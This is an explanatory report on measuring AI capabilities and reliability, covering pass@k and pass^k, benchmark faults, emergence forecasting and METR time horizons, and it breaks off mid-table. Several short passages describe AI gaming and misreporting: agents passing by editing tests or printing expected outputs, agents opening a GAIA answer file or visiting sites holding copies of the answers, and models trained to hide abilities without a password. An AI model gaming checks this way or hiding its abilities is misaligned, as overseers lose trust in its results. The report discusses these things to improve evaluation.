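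The 0.3% figure makes the difference between harnesses look smaller than it is. If about half of the runs succeed, it corresponds to a typical difference of just under three percentage points between harnesses, compared with about eight between models. The three harnesses were also general-purpose, while Claude Code comes from the company that trained the model. A developer who tries several reasonable harnesses may therefore see little change and still miss a large gain from one that suits the model unusually well.

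McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at AISI, measured how much more models can do when given more computing time. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and let them use far more tokens than most published tests allow. The models could also submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the runs, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right.

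| Benchmark | Type of task | Gain from a larger token budget (percentage points) | Gain from repeated submissions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 0.3 | 14.2 |

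Submitting more answers uses more tokens, so the two gains overlap and shouldn't be added together. Scores on the software engineering and command-line benchmarks rose little with a larger budget, partly because published tests of them already allow millions of tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

These gains also overstate what a user would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

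A model may need a very large token budget to succeed even once at a long, difficult task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a smaller budget could have repeated that task indefinitely without seeing a success.

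Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of the task, changes the model itself, not just the prompt. The training may therefore teach the model something new instead of bringing out what it could already do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, describes a way to distinguish the two. The researchers adjusted only a few of a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. Adjusting 10 to 100 recovered up to half of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave, and adjusting between thousands and tens of thousands recovered 95%. Such a small share of the parameters could hardly store a new skill, so most of the ability was probably there already.

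Fine-tuning sometimes uncovers no hidden ability. In *RELIC* (2025), models had to judge whether a string of symbols followed a grammar given in the prompt. Fine-tuning two small Gemma models on correctly labeled examples did not significantly improve their accuracy, which suggests that they lacked the ability and had not simply misunderstood the prompt.

Testers can check their elicitation methods on models whose abilities they already know. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Better prompts worked on multiple-choice questions, but on programming tasks only further training (fine-tuning) recovered the best-hidden abilities. An ability hidden on purpose may be harder to find than one nobody has noticed, but the result is still a reason to be wary of ruling out an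 ability because prompting alone didn't reveal it. Researchers also use fine-tuning to forecast what later models will do.

### Abilities that users find first

Even a careful developer will miss some abilities that users find after release. Suppose a model can do something once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of seeing it, while users who make a million attempts between them will see it about ten times. Users also try prompts, tools and tasks the developer never thought of. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models "sometimes long after initial release".

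User reports are better evidence that a model can do something than of how often it succeeds, because people share impressive results and rarely mention the failures that came before. To estimate the success rate, the developer has to run the same prompt many times and record every result.

Developers sometimes see an early sign of an ability and dismiss it because it looks clumsy. Andrew Mayne, who worked on the release of GPT-4 at OpenAI, gives an example in *The Uneven AI Frontier*. GPT-4 could interpret images but could not take in video. Before the launch, Mayne wrote a small program that cut a video into still frames and sent them to the model, which could then describe what was happening, such as somebody doing an exercise. The method was slow and took a lot of computing on long clips.

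According to Mayne, colleagues found this amusing but didn't consider it "true" video understanding. OpenAI decided not to mention it at launch, partly because of rumours that Google was building a real video model. Google later announced video understanding, which Mayne says worked the same way, by sampling frames and sending them to an image model. Mayne also regrets not doing more with early prompts that got models to work through problems step by step, an approach that later became central to reasoning models.

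This is one person's recollection, and Mayne had reason to feel overlooked. The colleagues had a point about the cost. But someone who wants a description of a clip has little reason to care whether the model takes in video "properly". It would have been more useful to ask how often the descriptions were right and how quickly the cost was likely to fall.

GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems on a single attempt. That score alone would have given OpenAI little reason to continue, but its researchers thought the simpler programs GPT-3 could write were promising. Descendants of OpenAI's Codex model later powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

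### False signs of ability

More attempts produce more false successes as well as more real ones. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time, but its pass@10, the chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts, is 94%. Hu and colleagues therefore limit PassUntil to tasks on which random guessing would essentially never succeed. For a test that asked the model to name a film from a row of emoji, they removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It". McFadyen and colleagues dropped the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model that is told which answers are wrong can work through the options.

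Models can also guess the right answer to questions that aren't multiple choice. Brown and colleagues report that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, got 0.27% of a set of maths problems right on one attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts. They checked only the final answer, so some of that 57% may be luck. If an answer is a whole number between 1 and 100, 10,000 random guesses will almost certainly include it.

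Developers can read a model's working to check whether its correct answers rest on valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues did this for 105 correct answers from the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them. That is reassuring about Llama on school-level problems, but it doesn't show that the same is true of Pythia. Another useful check would be to compare a model's results with those of a program that guesses common answers.

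A model can also appear to have an ability because it saw the test questions during training. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, where more than ten repositories held solutions to problems from one popular programming contest. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so a high score from a newer model is weaker evidence of ability. Testers can search the training data for the questions, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's arithmetic questions, or change the names and numbers in a question and see whether the model still solves it. Writing new questions after the training data was collected is safer still.

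Faulty graders are a particular danger with repeated sampling. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, a model with no ability will appear to solve 63% of tasks within 100 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same program, so a program might pass only by chance. Graders can also reject correct answers. On 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

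To catch these faults, testers can run the grader several times on a known correct answer, and then on an empty answer and some plausible wrong ones. They should also read the attempts that passed, which takes little time when successes are rare.

An agent may also pass by exploiting the grader, for example by editing the tests or by writing a program that prints the expected results without calculating them. To guard against this, testers can keep the tests where the agent can't change them and run the program on inputs the agent hasn't seen.

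## How is dependability measured once an ability has appeared?

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which suits a developer looking for an early sign of an ability. Someone who wants to rely on the ability needs a stricter measure, usually pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Consistency matters in customer service because an agent that grants one customer a refund should also grant the next customer's identical request.

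If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is p^k. For a whole benchmark, testers average p^k over the tasks. The gap between a steady agent and an erratic one with the same average success rate grows with k. For example, a steady agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^20 of 60%. An erratic agent with a 60% chance of solving each task has a pass^20 of 0.6^20, or about 0.004%.

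Most agents fall between these two. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the agent never fails, so the choice of k matters a good deal. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^20 of 82% but a pass^200 of 13%.

### Two ways to estimate pass^k

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, give the example of an agent that succeeds in eight attempts out of ten. They use the counterpart of the pass@k formula, where n is the number of attempts and c the number of successes:

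pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

One way to estimate pass^k, the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed, is to calculate the share of all possible selections of k recorded attempts that contain only successes. If a model succeeds in eight of ten attempts, there are 45 ways to choose eight attempts from the ten, and only one leaves out both failures, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate instead raises the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 0.8^8, or 17%.

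If the agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is 16.8%. If a tester repeated the ten-attempt experiment many times, the plug-in estimates would average about 29%. The agent will sometimes succeed ten times out of ten by luck, which the plug-in method scores as 100%, and these lucky results raise the average by more than the unlucky ones lower it. The selection method would average exactly 16.8%, but it can give only four answers here: 100% for ten successes, 20% for nine, 2.2% for eight and zero for anything less.

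The selection method therefore works well for an average over many tasks but poorly for a single task. Ten attempts are too few to support Agarwal and colleagues' interpretation of the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. With eight successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 44% to 97%, so the true pass^8 could be anywhere from 0.2% to 82%.

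The paper's own results have the same problem. A customer-support agent attempted each task 16 times with each of several simulated personalities. When the task was to check whether a customer could have a refund, the success rate ranged from 88% to 94% across personalities, and pass^8 ranged from 23% to 50%. A single attempt accounts for both ranges, since 88% is 14 successes out of 16 and 94% is 15. On two other tasks the agent succeeded all 16 times, which the paper calls perfectly reliable. An agent with a true success rate of 83% would succeed 16 times in a row about one time in 20, and its pass^8 would be 22%.

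### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

Pass^k is more informative when testers have many tasks and many attempts at each. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 tasks at five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, an online bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up records, follows a company policy and makes changes in a database. An attempt passes only if the database ends up in exactly the right state, with no missing, wrong or extra changes. On 30 of the tasks, the agent's final message must also meet requirements. Each model made 20 attempts at every task.

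| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@20 (%) | Reported pass^20 (%) | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 91.1 | 30.6 | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 93.9 | 17.6 | 68 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3 | 84.8 | 11.75 | 44 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1 | 56.2 | 15.5 | 70 | 222 |

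GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on a single attempt, but Astra is much more consistent. Across repeated attempts, its results were mixed on a quarter of the tasks, compared with four-fifths for Kimi-K3. Astra ranks fifth of the 18 models on pass@1 and second on pass^20.

Of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed, Kimi-K3 passed at least 116 one or more times. Those tasks were therefore possible, and Astra probably made the same mistake each time it tried one, or read the policy in a way that the grader rejected.

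The reported pass^20 figures can be higher than the share of tasks a model passed on all 20 attempts, because Li and colleagues used the plug-in method. They chose it because the selection method gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so barely distinguishes between weak models. When the number of attempts equals k, as it does here, the selection method gives the share of tasks the model passed every time. For GPT-5.2 that is 44 of 507, or 8.7%, compared with the reported 11.75%. The reported figure is higher because it gives partial credit for tasks with some failures, so a task passed 19 times out of 20 adds nothing to the count of 44 but counts as 36% of a task in the plug-in figure. Claude Opus 5's reported 47.53% seems to be a selection-method figure, since it matches 241 out of 507. Its plug-in figure would be somewhat higher, so it would still rank first.

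Some of the inconsistency comes from the simulated customer rather than the models under test. The customer was a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose wording varied between attempts and which sometimes made things up. An automated audit flagged unsupported or contradictory statements in 24% of the customer's follow-up messages to GPT-5.2, but in only 1.7% of those to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. Even so, GPT-5.2 may have had a less reliable customer, which could explain some of its inconsistency.

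### Failures that look like successes

Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts into four categories. On average across 14 models, 80% of failures involved a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. In 10% the agent changed the database wrongly, in 7% it left the user's request unresolved, and in 3% it never made the change the task required. The researchers checked for tool problems first, so an attempt with both a tool error and a wrong update went into the tool category. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that tool problems caused that many failures.

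In one example, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for permission to make changes. The policy required the agent to handle this as a new access request. The agent tried to grant the new permission directly, but the tool rejected the call because the employee already had access, and the agent didn't recover from the error.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents cope well with broken tools, but many of the faults in their experiment were probably temporary, such as timeouts, which an agent can overcome by trying again. Retrying would not have helped the bank's agent, which needed to do something different.

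Most of the failures would have been hard to notice without checking the database. In a sample of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 81% ended normally after the agent had made at least one change, and 67% also had no error in the last tool response. The database check can also miss failures. On 477 of the 507 tasks, it doesn't cover the agent's final message, so an agent could update the record correctly, tell the customer something false and still pass.

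Agents are also inconsistent in industrial data analysis. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 tasks, with three attempts at each. Depending on the model, pass@3 was between 23% and 37%, and pass^3 between 10% and 29%. Agents regularly made mistakes when an intermediate check showed that the data couldn't support the next analysis. They took the right path only 19% of the time in these cases, compared with 92% when the check showed that the data could support it. In 174 cases, an agent correctly reported the failed check but carried on anyway.

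The grading was strict, because it counted any forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent left the result out of its report. Experts who read a sample of reports estimated that agents had acted on invalid evidence in 47% of these cases. That is still a serious problem, and repeating the task would do little to reveal it, because agents made the error so regularly.

### Four dimensions of reliability

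Pass^k measures only whether an agent keeps succeeding under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University wanted a broader measure, so they looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries treat reliability. They settled on twelve metrics in four groups.

| Dimension | Number of metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and use similar resources |
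| Robustness | 3 | How much of the agent's accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | 3 | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | 2 | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations could do |

The measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved a task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With five runs per task, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Testers average the scores over all tasks. If p were known exactly, an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest would score 1, while an agent that solves each task 60% of the time would score 0.04.

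An earlier version of the formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, so four successes out of five counted as no better than three. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the Princeton group corrected it. The new formula gives slightly high scores because five runs often agree by luck. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average, not 0. The group chose this deliberately because it wanted to describe the runs it had observed rather than estimate the results of other runs.

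The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety, which is measured separately, because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaved well 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score highly. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones on the safety measures. The most common violation in the customer-service tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

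### Has reliability improved less than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, the 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability.

Part of that contrast comes from how the scores work. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than most of the others, mainly because it fails regularly. An agent that improves from always failing a task to sometimes solving it becomes less consistent, and regains its score only once it nearly always succeeds. Robustness compares an agent's accuracy under difficult conditions with its own normal accuracy, and most agents already score above 0.9, so there is little room for improvement.

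Most of the difference in overall reliability between the lowest-scoring agent and the highest comes from predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.84. Consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94. But predictability partly reflects accuracy, and is more closely tied to it than the other two are. For example, an agent that always said it was certain to succeed would get a predictability score equal to its success rate.

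The scores for consistent outcomes alone are more encouraging than the overall score. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, and the next ten between 0.55 and 0.73. An agent that scores 0.69 had mixed results on between a third and a half of the tasks, and one that scores 0.85 on roughly a fifth. The improvement is substantial but uneven. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, the benchmark of general assistant work.

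Thinkingbox makes it possible to check the finding against later models. GPT-5.2, which both studies tested, passed 44 tasks in all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so on 231 tasks, although its success rate was only 12 percentage points higher. The success rate roughly doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5, while the number of tasks passed every time more than tripled. Progress was not steady, since GPT-5.6-sol passed 82 tasks every time, compared with 128 for the older GPT-5.4.

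The pass^20 measure exaggerates gains at high success rates. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 90% to 99%, its pass^20 rises from 12% to 82%. A researcher could use pass^20 to argue that reliability is improving faster than accuracy, or the Princeton score to argue the opposite. Comparing models with equal accuracy, such as Astra and Kimi-K3, is more informative. That comparison suggests that some recent models are much more consistent than others of similar ability, but it doesn't support a general rule that reliability lags behind accuracy.

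Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability would make separate reliability measurements unnecessary only if a model never failed, and that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. Astra and Kimi-K3 are good evidence for this argument. The researchers also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas several times probably doesn't want the same list each time.

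### Why 99% is hard to measure

Some uses need an agent to succeed at least 99% of the time, and showing that one does takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident of a 99% success rate, a tester needs 299 successes in a row, or about 470 trials in total if one of them fails. For a 99.99% success rate, the tester needs about 30,000 successes in a row.

Even an agent with a 99.9% success rate has only a 74% chance of passing the shorter test, which requires 299 attempts without a failure. Comparing two good agents takes many more attempts. A tester would need more than 4,000 with each to reliably tell a 99% success rate from a 99.5% one.

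Safety-critical industries often require much higher reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic error. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also model how a system might fail, but nobody can yet do this well for a large language model.

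Repeating the same tasks isn't enough, because the agent may fail on tasks that the test left out. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two sources of error. If a tester draws M tasks at random and runs each one N times, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the agent's success rate across tasks, and E[p(1 − p)] is the variance of a single attempt's outcome, averaged over tasks. Adding more tasks reduces both terms, while adding more attempts per task reduces only the second.

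With 50 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for the agent that has a 60% chance on every task. For the agent that always solves 60% of tasks, it is about 7 points, and further attempts at the same tasks would not reduce it. The Thinkingbox results show the same effect. Each model made 10,140 attempts, and the standard error was 2.0 points for the steadier Astra and 1.6 for Kimi-K3. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will do. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks.

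Faulty test items limit what a benchmark can measure. If 1% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent will score about 99%, and nobody can tell from the score whether the remaining failures are the agent's. Real benchmarks often have a much higher share of faulty items, as the airline tasks in τ-bench did. Peng and colleagues report that experts who reviewed 60 decisions from the industrial benchmark disagreed with its labels on five.

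Faults in the test setup can also raise scores. A Princeton University group found that its agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers, and that some went straight to websites that had copies of the answers. The group blocked access to both before publishing its final results.

Pass^k is especially sensitive to random faults, because one fault fails a whole series of attempts. Thinkingbox counts technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failures. Of the 9,157 conversations that Li and colleagues audited, 63 (0.7%) ended in a technical error. If errors occurred at random at that rate, an otherwise perfect agent would pass only about 87% of tasks 20 times in a row.

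When a language model does the grading, its mistakes can outnumber the failures the tester wants to count. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones. An agent that is right 99% of the time will score 94.1%, and one that is right 99.9% of the time will score 94.9%. The second agent fails a tenth as often, but the scores differ by less than one percentage point.

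*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for this. The tester measures the grader's error rates on answers already known to be right or wrong, then uses those rates to estimate the true score from the observed one. The correction is sound, but near 99% it depends heavily on precise error rates. In this example, an error of one percentage point in the estimated share of correct answers that the grader accepts would shift the corrected score by about 1.1 points, more than the better agent's entire failure rate.

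## Can anyone predict when an unreliable ability will become dependable?

Forecasters can predict the average progress of AI models fairly well, but nobody can yet say with much confidence when a particular ability will appear or become dependable. This is partly because a model can improve for a long time while its score on a task stays near zero, and then the score rises quickly. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether these jumps are real.

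### The dispute over sudden jumps

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Developers track its loss, a number that falls as its predictions improve. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as they add data, parameters and computing power, but scores on particular tasks often rise less smoothly. GPT-3, for example, was far better at three-digit addition than the next largest model in its family.

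In 2022 Wei and other researchers drew attention to jumps of this kind, which they called emergence. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved suddenly. If abilities really appear this way, testing small models won't show what a larger one will be able to do.

Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will get the whole answer right only 0.1% of the time. At 90% per token, that rises to 35%, and at 99%, to 90%. A tester who counted correct tokens would see a much gentler rise, from an average of 5 out of 10 to 9 and then 9.9.

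A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 such questions, the 50% model would score zero about nine times out of ten, and the tester would conclude that it had no ability. Schaeffer and the others were right that a score of zero can hide steady progress. Hu and colleagues' PassUntil method, which keeps sampling until an answer passes, is one way to detect it.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every jump, though. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to the right answer on two multiple-choice benchmarks. This measure gives partial credit, yet improvement still began suddenly on both.

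*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives a sharper example. Howe tested copies of the Pythia models saved at intervals during training, measuring how much better each copy predicted a random sequence of tokens the second time it appeared in the text. After about 1 billion tokens of training, the repetition barely helped. In the next saved copies, after about 2 billion, it made the probability given to the right token roughly 16,000 times as high. The change may have been gradual between those two points, but it took up a tiny part of the training.

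Wei and the others were also right that users need the whole answer to be correct. A program with nine correct tokens and one wrong one may not run. An ability can become dependable quickly even if the underlying model improves slowly. For a ten-token answer, raising accuracy per token from 99% to 99.9% cuts the share of wrong answers from about 10% to 1%.

### Predicting from weaker models

Abilities are easiest to forecast when some models already have them in part. Snell and colleagues say that once models score above chance on a task and are improving smoothly, researchers can predict later models' scores very accurately.

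In 2024, Ruan and others proposed observational scaling laws, which use scores from many existing models, so researchers don't have to train a new series of models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and these correlations help researchers estimate how a stronger model will do on a particular task. The method predicts a model's average score but not how consistent the model will be.

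Prediction is hardest for tasks on which every existing model scores at chance. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of the task and found that fine-tuned models start to improve earlier in pretraining than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. The improvement starts earlier still with more fine-tuning examples.

They first described a model's score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

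Here L is the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, and then rises at a rate set by A. Forecasting emergence means estimating E before any model has reached it.

The researchers fine-tuned their models on different amounts of data, D, and found that the starting point followed the curve

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are numbers fitted to the results. They then followed this curve back to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt. The result is a forecast of when a model will begin to manage the task without any fine-tuning.

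Snell and colleagues tested the method on saved copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks, covering exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and grammar (CoLA). On all four, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true loss. An error of 0.1 nats means that the probability the model typically gives to the right token is off by about 10%. Because loss falls slowly, reducing it by that much can take a lot of extra computing power.

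The method worked on MMLU for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much computing power as those used to make the forecast, and on CommonsenseQA for models trained with up to 1.9 times as much. If a developer used four times as much computing power for each new model, the MMLU forecast would reach about one model ahead and the CommonsenseQA forecast less than half that far.

These forecasts were also made after the fact, since larger models could already do all four benchmarks. The method needs training examples, often at least several hundred, which may not exist for an unusual ability. It is also based on pretraining loss, but much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

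E marks the point where a model begins to do better than guessing. The model may need far more training before anyone can depend on it, and the method does not estimate how much more.

### Predicting within a training run

Howe tried to forecast when a single model would learn induction during training. Induction means noticing that a sequence appeared earlier in the text and predicting that it will continue in the same way. Researchers already knew that before a model can do this, it forms a component that looks back at the previous token.

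Howe trained 30 small models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The models developed induction after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps.

An alarm went off when the earlier component reached a set strength, typically 975 steps before induction arrived. That was about 15% of the way from the start of training to induction's arrival. Howe used half of the runs to set a 300-step window for each forecast, and induction arrived within the window in all 15 other runs. The same rule succeeded in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs in a new language.

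A simpler alarm based on training loss ranked the runs from earliest to latest just as well, but it typically gave only 50 steps of notice, by which time the jump had begun. The first signs of induction in these models' behaviour indicated that the full ability was coming, but had almost no correlation with when it arrived (−0.03).

Howe also checked for false alarms, which few earlier studies had done. The alarm didn't go off in any of the models that couldn't learn induction because their training data contained no repetition or they had only one layer. But when Howe designed a language in which the component was useful for something else, the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. Requiring a change in behaviour as well as the component removed these false alarms and increased the typical warning to 1,900 steps. This is encouraging, but ten runs can't rule out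 a false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

The gap between the alarm and the ability didn't stay at 975 steps when Howe changed how the models trained. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, made the gap 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically went off 84% of the way to the ability, so an alarm at step 5,000 would suggest that the ability will arrive at about step 5,950.

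In Howe's experiments on a different set of 466 training runs, the forecaster with the fewest false alarms under normal training gave almost no advance warning when the training method changed. Such alarms may therefore be unreliable for large models, because developers change their methods often. Developers also don't know which components come before most useful abilities. For example, nobody has found a component whose appearance shows that a model will soon be able to handle insurance claims.

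### Luck between training runs

The variation in Howe's runs was modest, but luck can decide whether a model learns some abilities at all. Zhao and others (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of the same small models with different random seeds. On some tasks, the copies split into one group that learned the task and one that didn't. The share that learned it rose gradually as the models grew.

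Random variation between training runs could also explain sudden jumps. Suppose 30% of runs produce an ability at one model size and 70% do at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of finding the ability only in the larger model, which would look like emergence, and a 9% chance of finding it only in the smaller one.

Developers can repeat small training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. Repeating the training of their largest models would usually cost too much, so they train each one once, and even an accurate forecast of the average outcome could be wrong about that model.

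### How METR measures time horizons

METR takes a broader approach and tracks how models improve across a set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, as a measure easier to interpret than a benchmark score.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each one. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer. The model's chance of completing a task of length t is

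P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here T is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the curve is 80%. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is 1/4 of T and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of T. Toby Ord's half-life model uses a different curve, so it gives different ratios.

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result greatly. METR also warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it used until autumn 2026, because the suite has too few tasks of that length.

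Many of the long tasks also have uncertain lengths. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes that suite, 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those. The other 26 lengths are estimates.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty about human task times affects METR's results. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. But the time the horizon takes to double never changed by more than 10%. METR's trend is therefore more trustworthy than its figure for any one model.

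### How fast the horizon is growing

The doubling time depends on which period and which tasks METR uses.

| Models released | Doubling time on the original suite (days) | Doubling time on the 2026 suite (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The 2026 figure for the whole period uses the original suite for the oldest models, so it isn't an independent check. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made progress since 2023 look faster. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

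A further METR update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, uses much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

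A steady doubling time doesn't mean models are improving at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

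This might explain some of the faster growth in 2024, when the best models were passing through the easy stretch. It can't explain the later growth, which was on tasks beyond that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later, a doubling every 3.3 months.

An essay from August 2026, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the more general objection that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI ability has equal steps. A small rise in a score can therefore reflect a large improvement, and vice versa. The objection is sound, and a good reason not to read much into whether the curve on a chart is bending. It matters less for predicting when models will handle tasks of a particular length.

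### Do the 50% and 80% horizons grow together?

If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, builders can estimate how long an ability will take to go from working half the time to working 80% of the time. METR says the two trends are very similar and expects similar trends at higher success rates. But the gap between the horizons varies a good deal from model to model. The table shows METR's figures for four leading models and the 99% horizons its formula would imply.

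| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 15% | Under 1 second |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% | 38 seconds |
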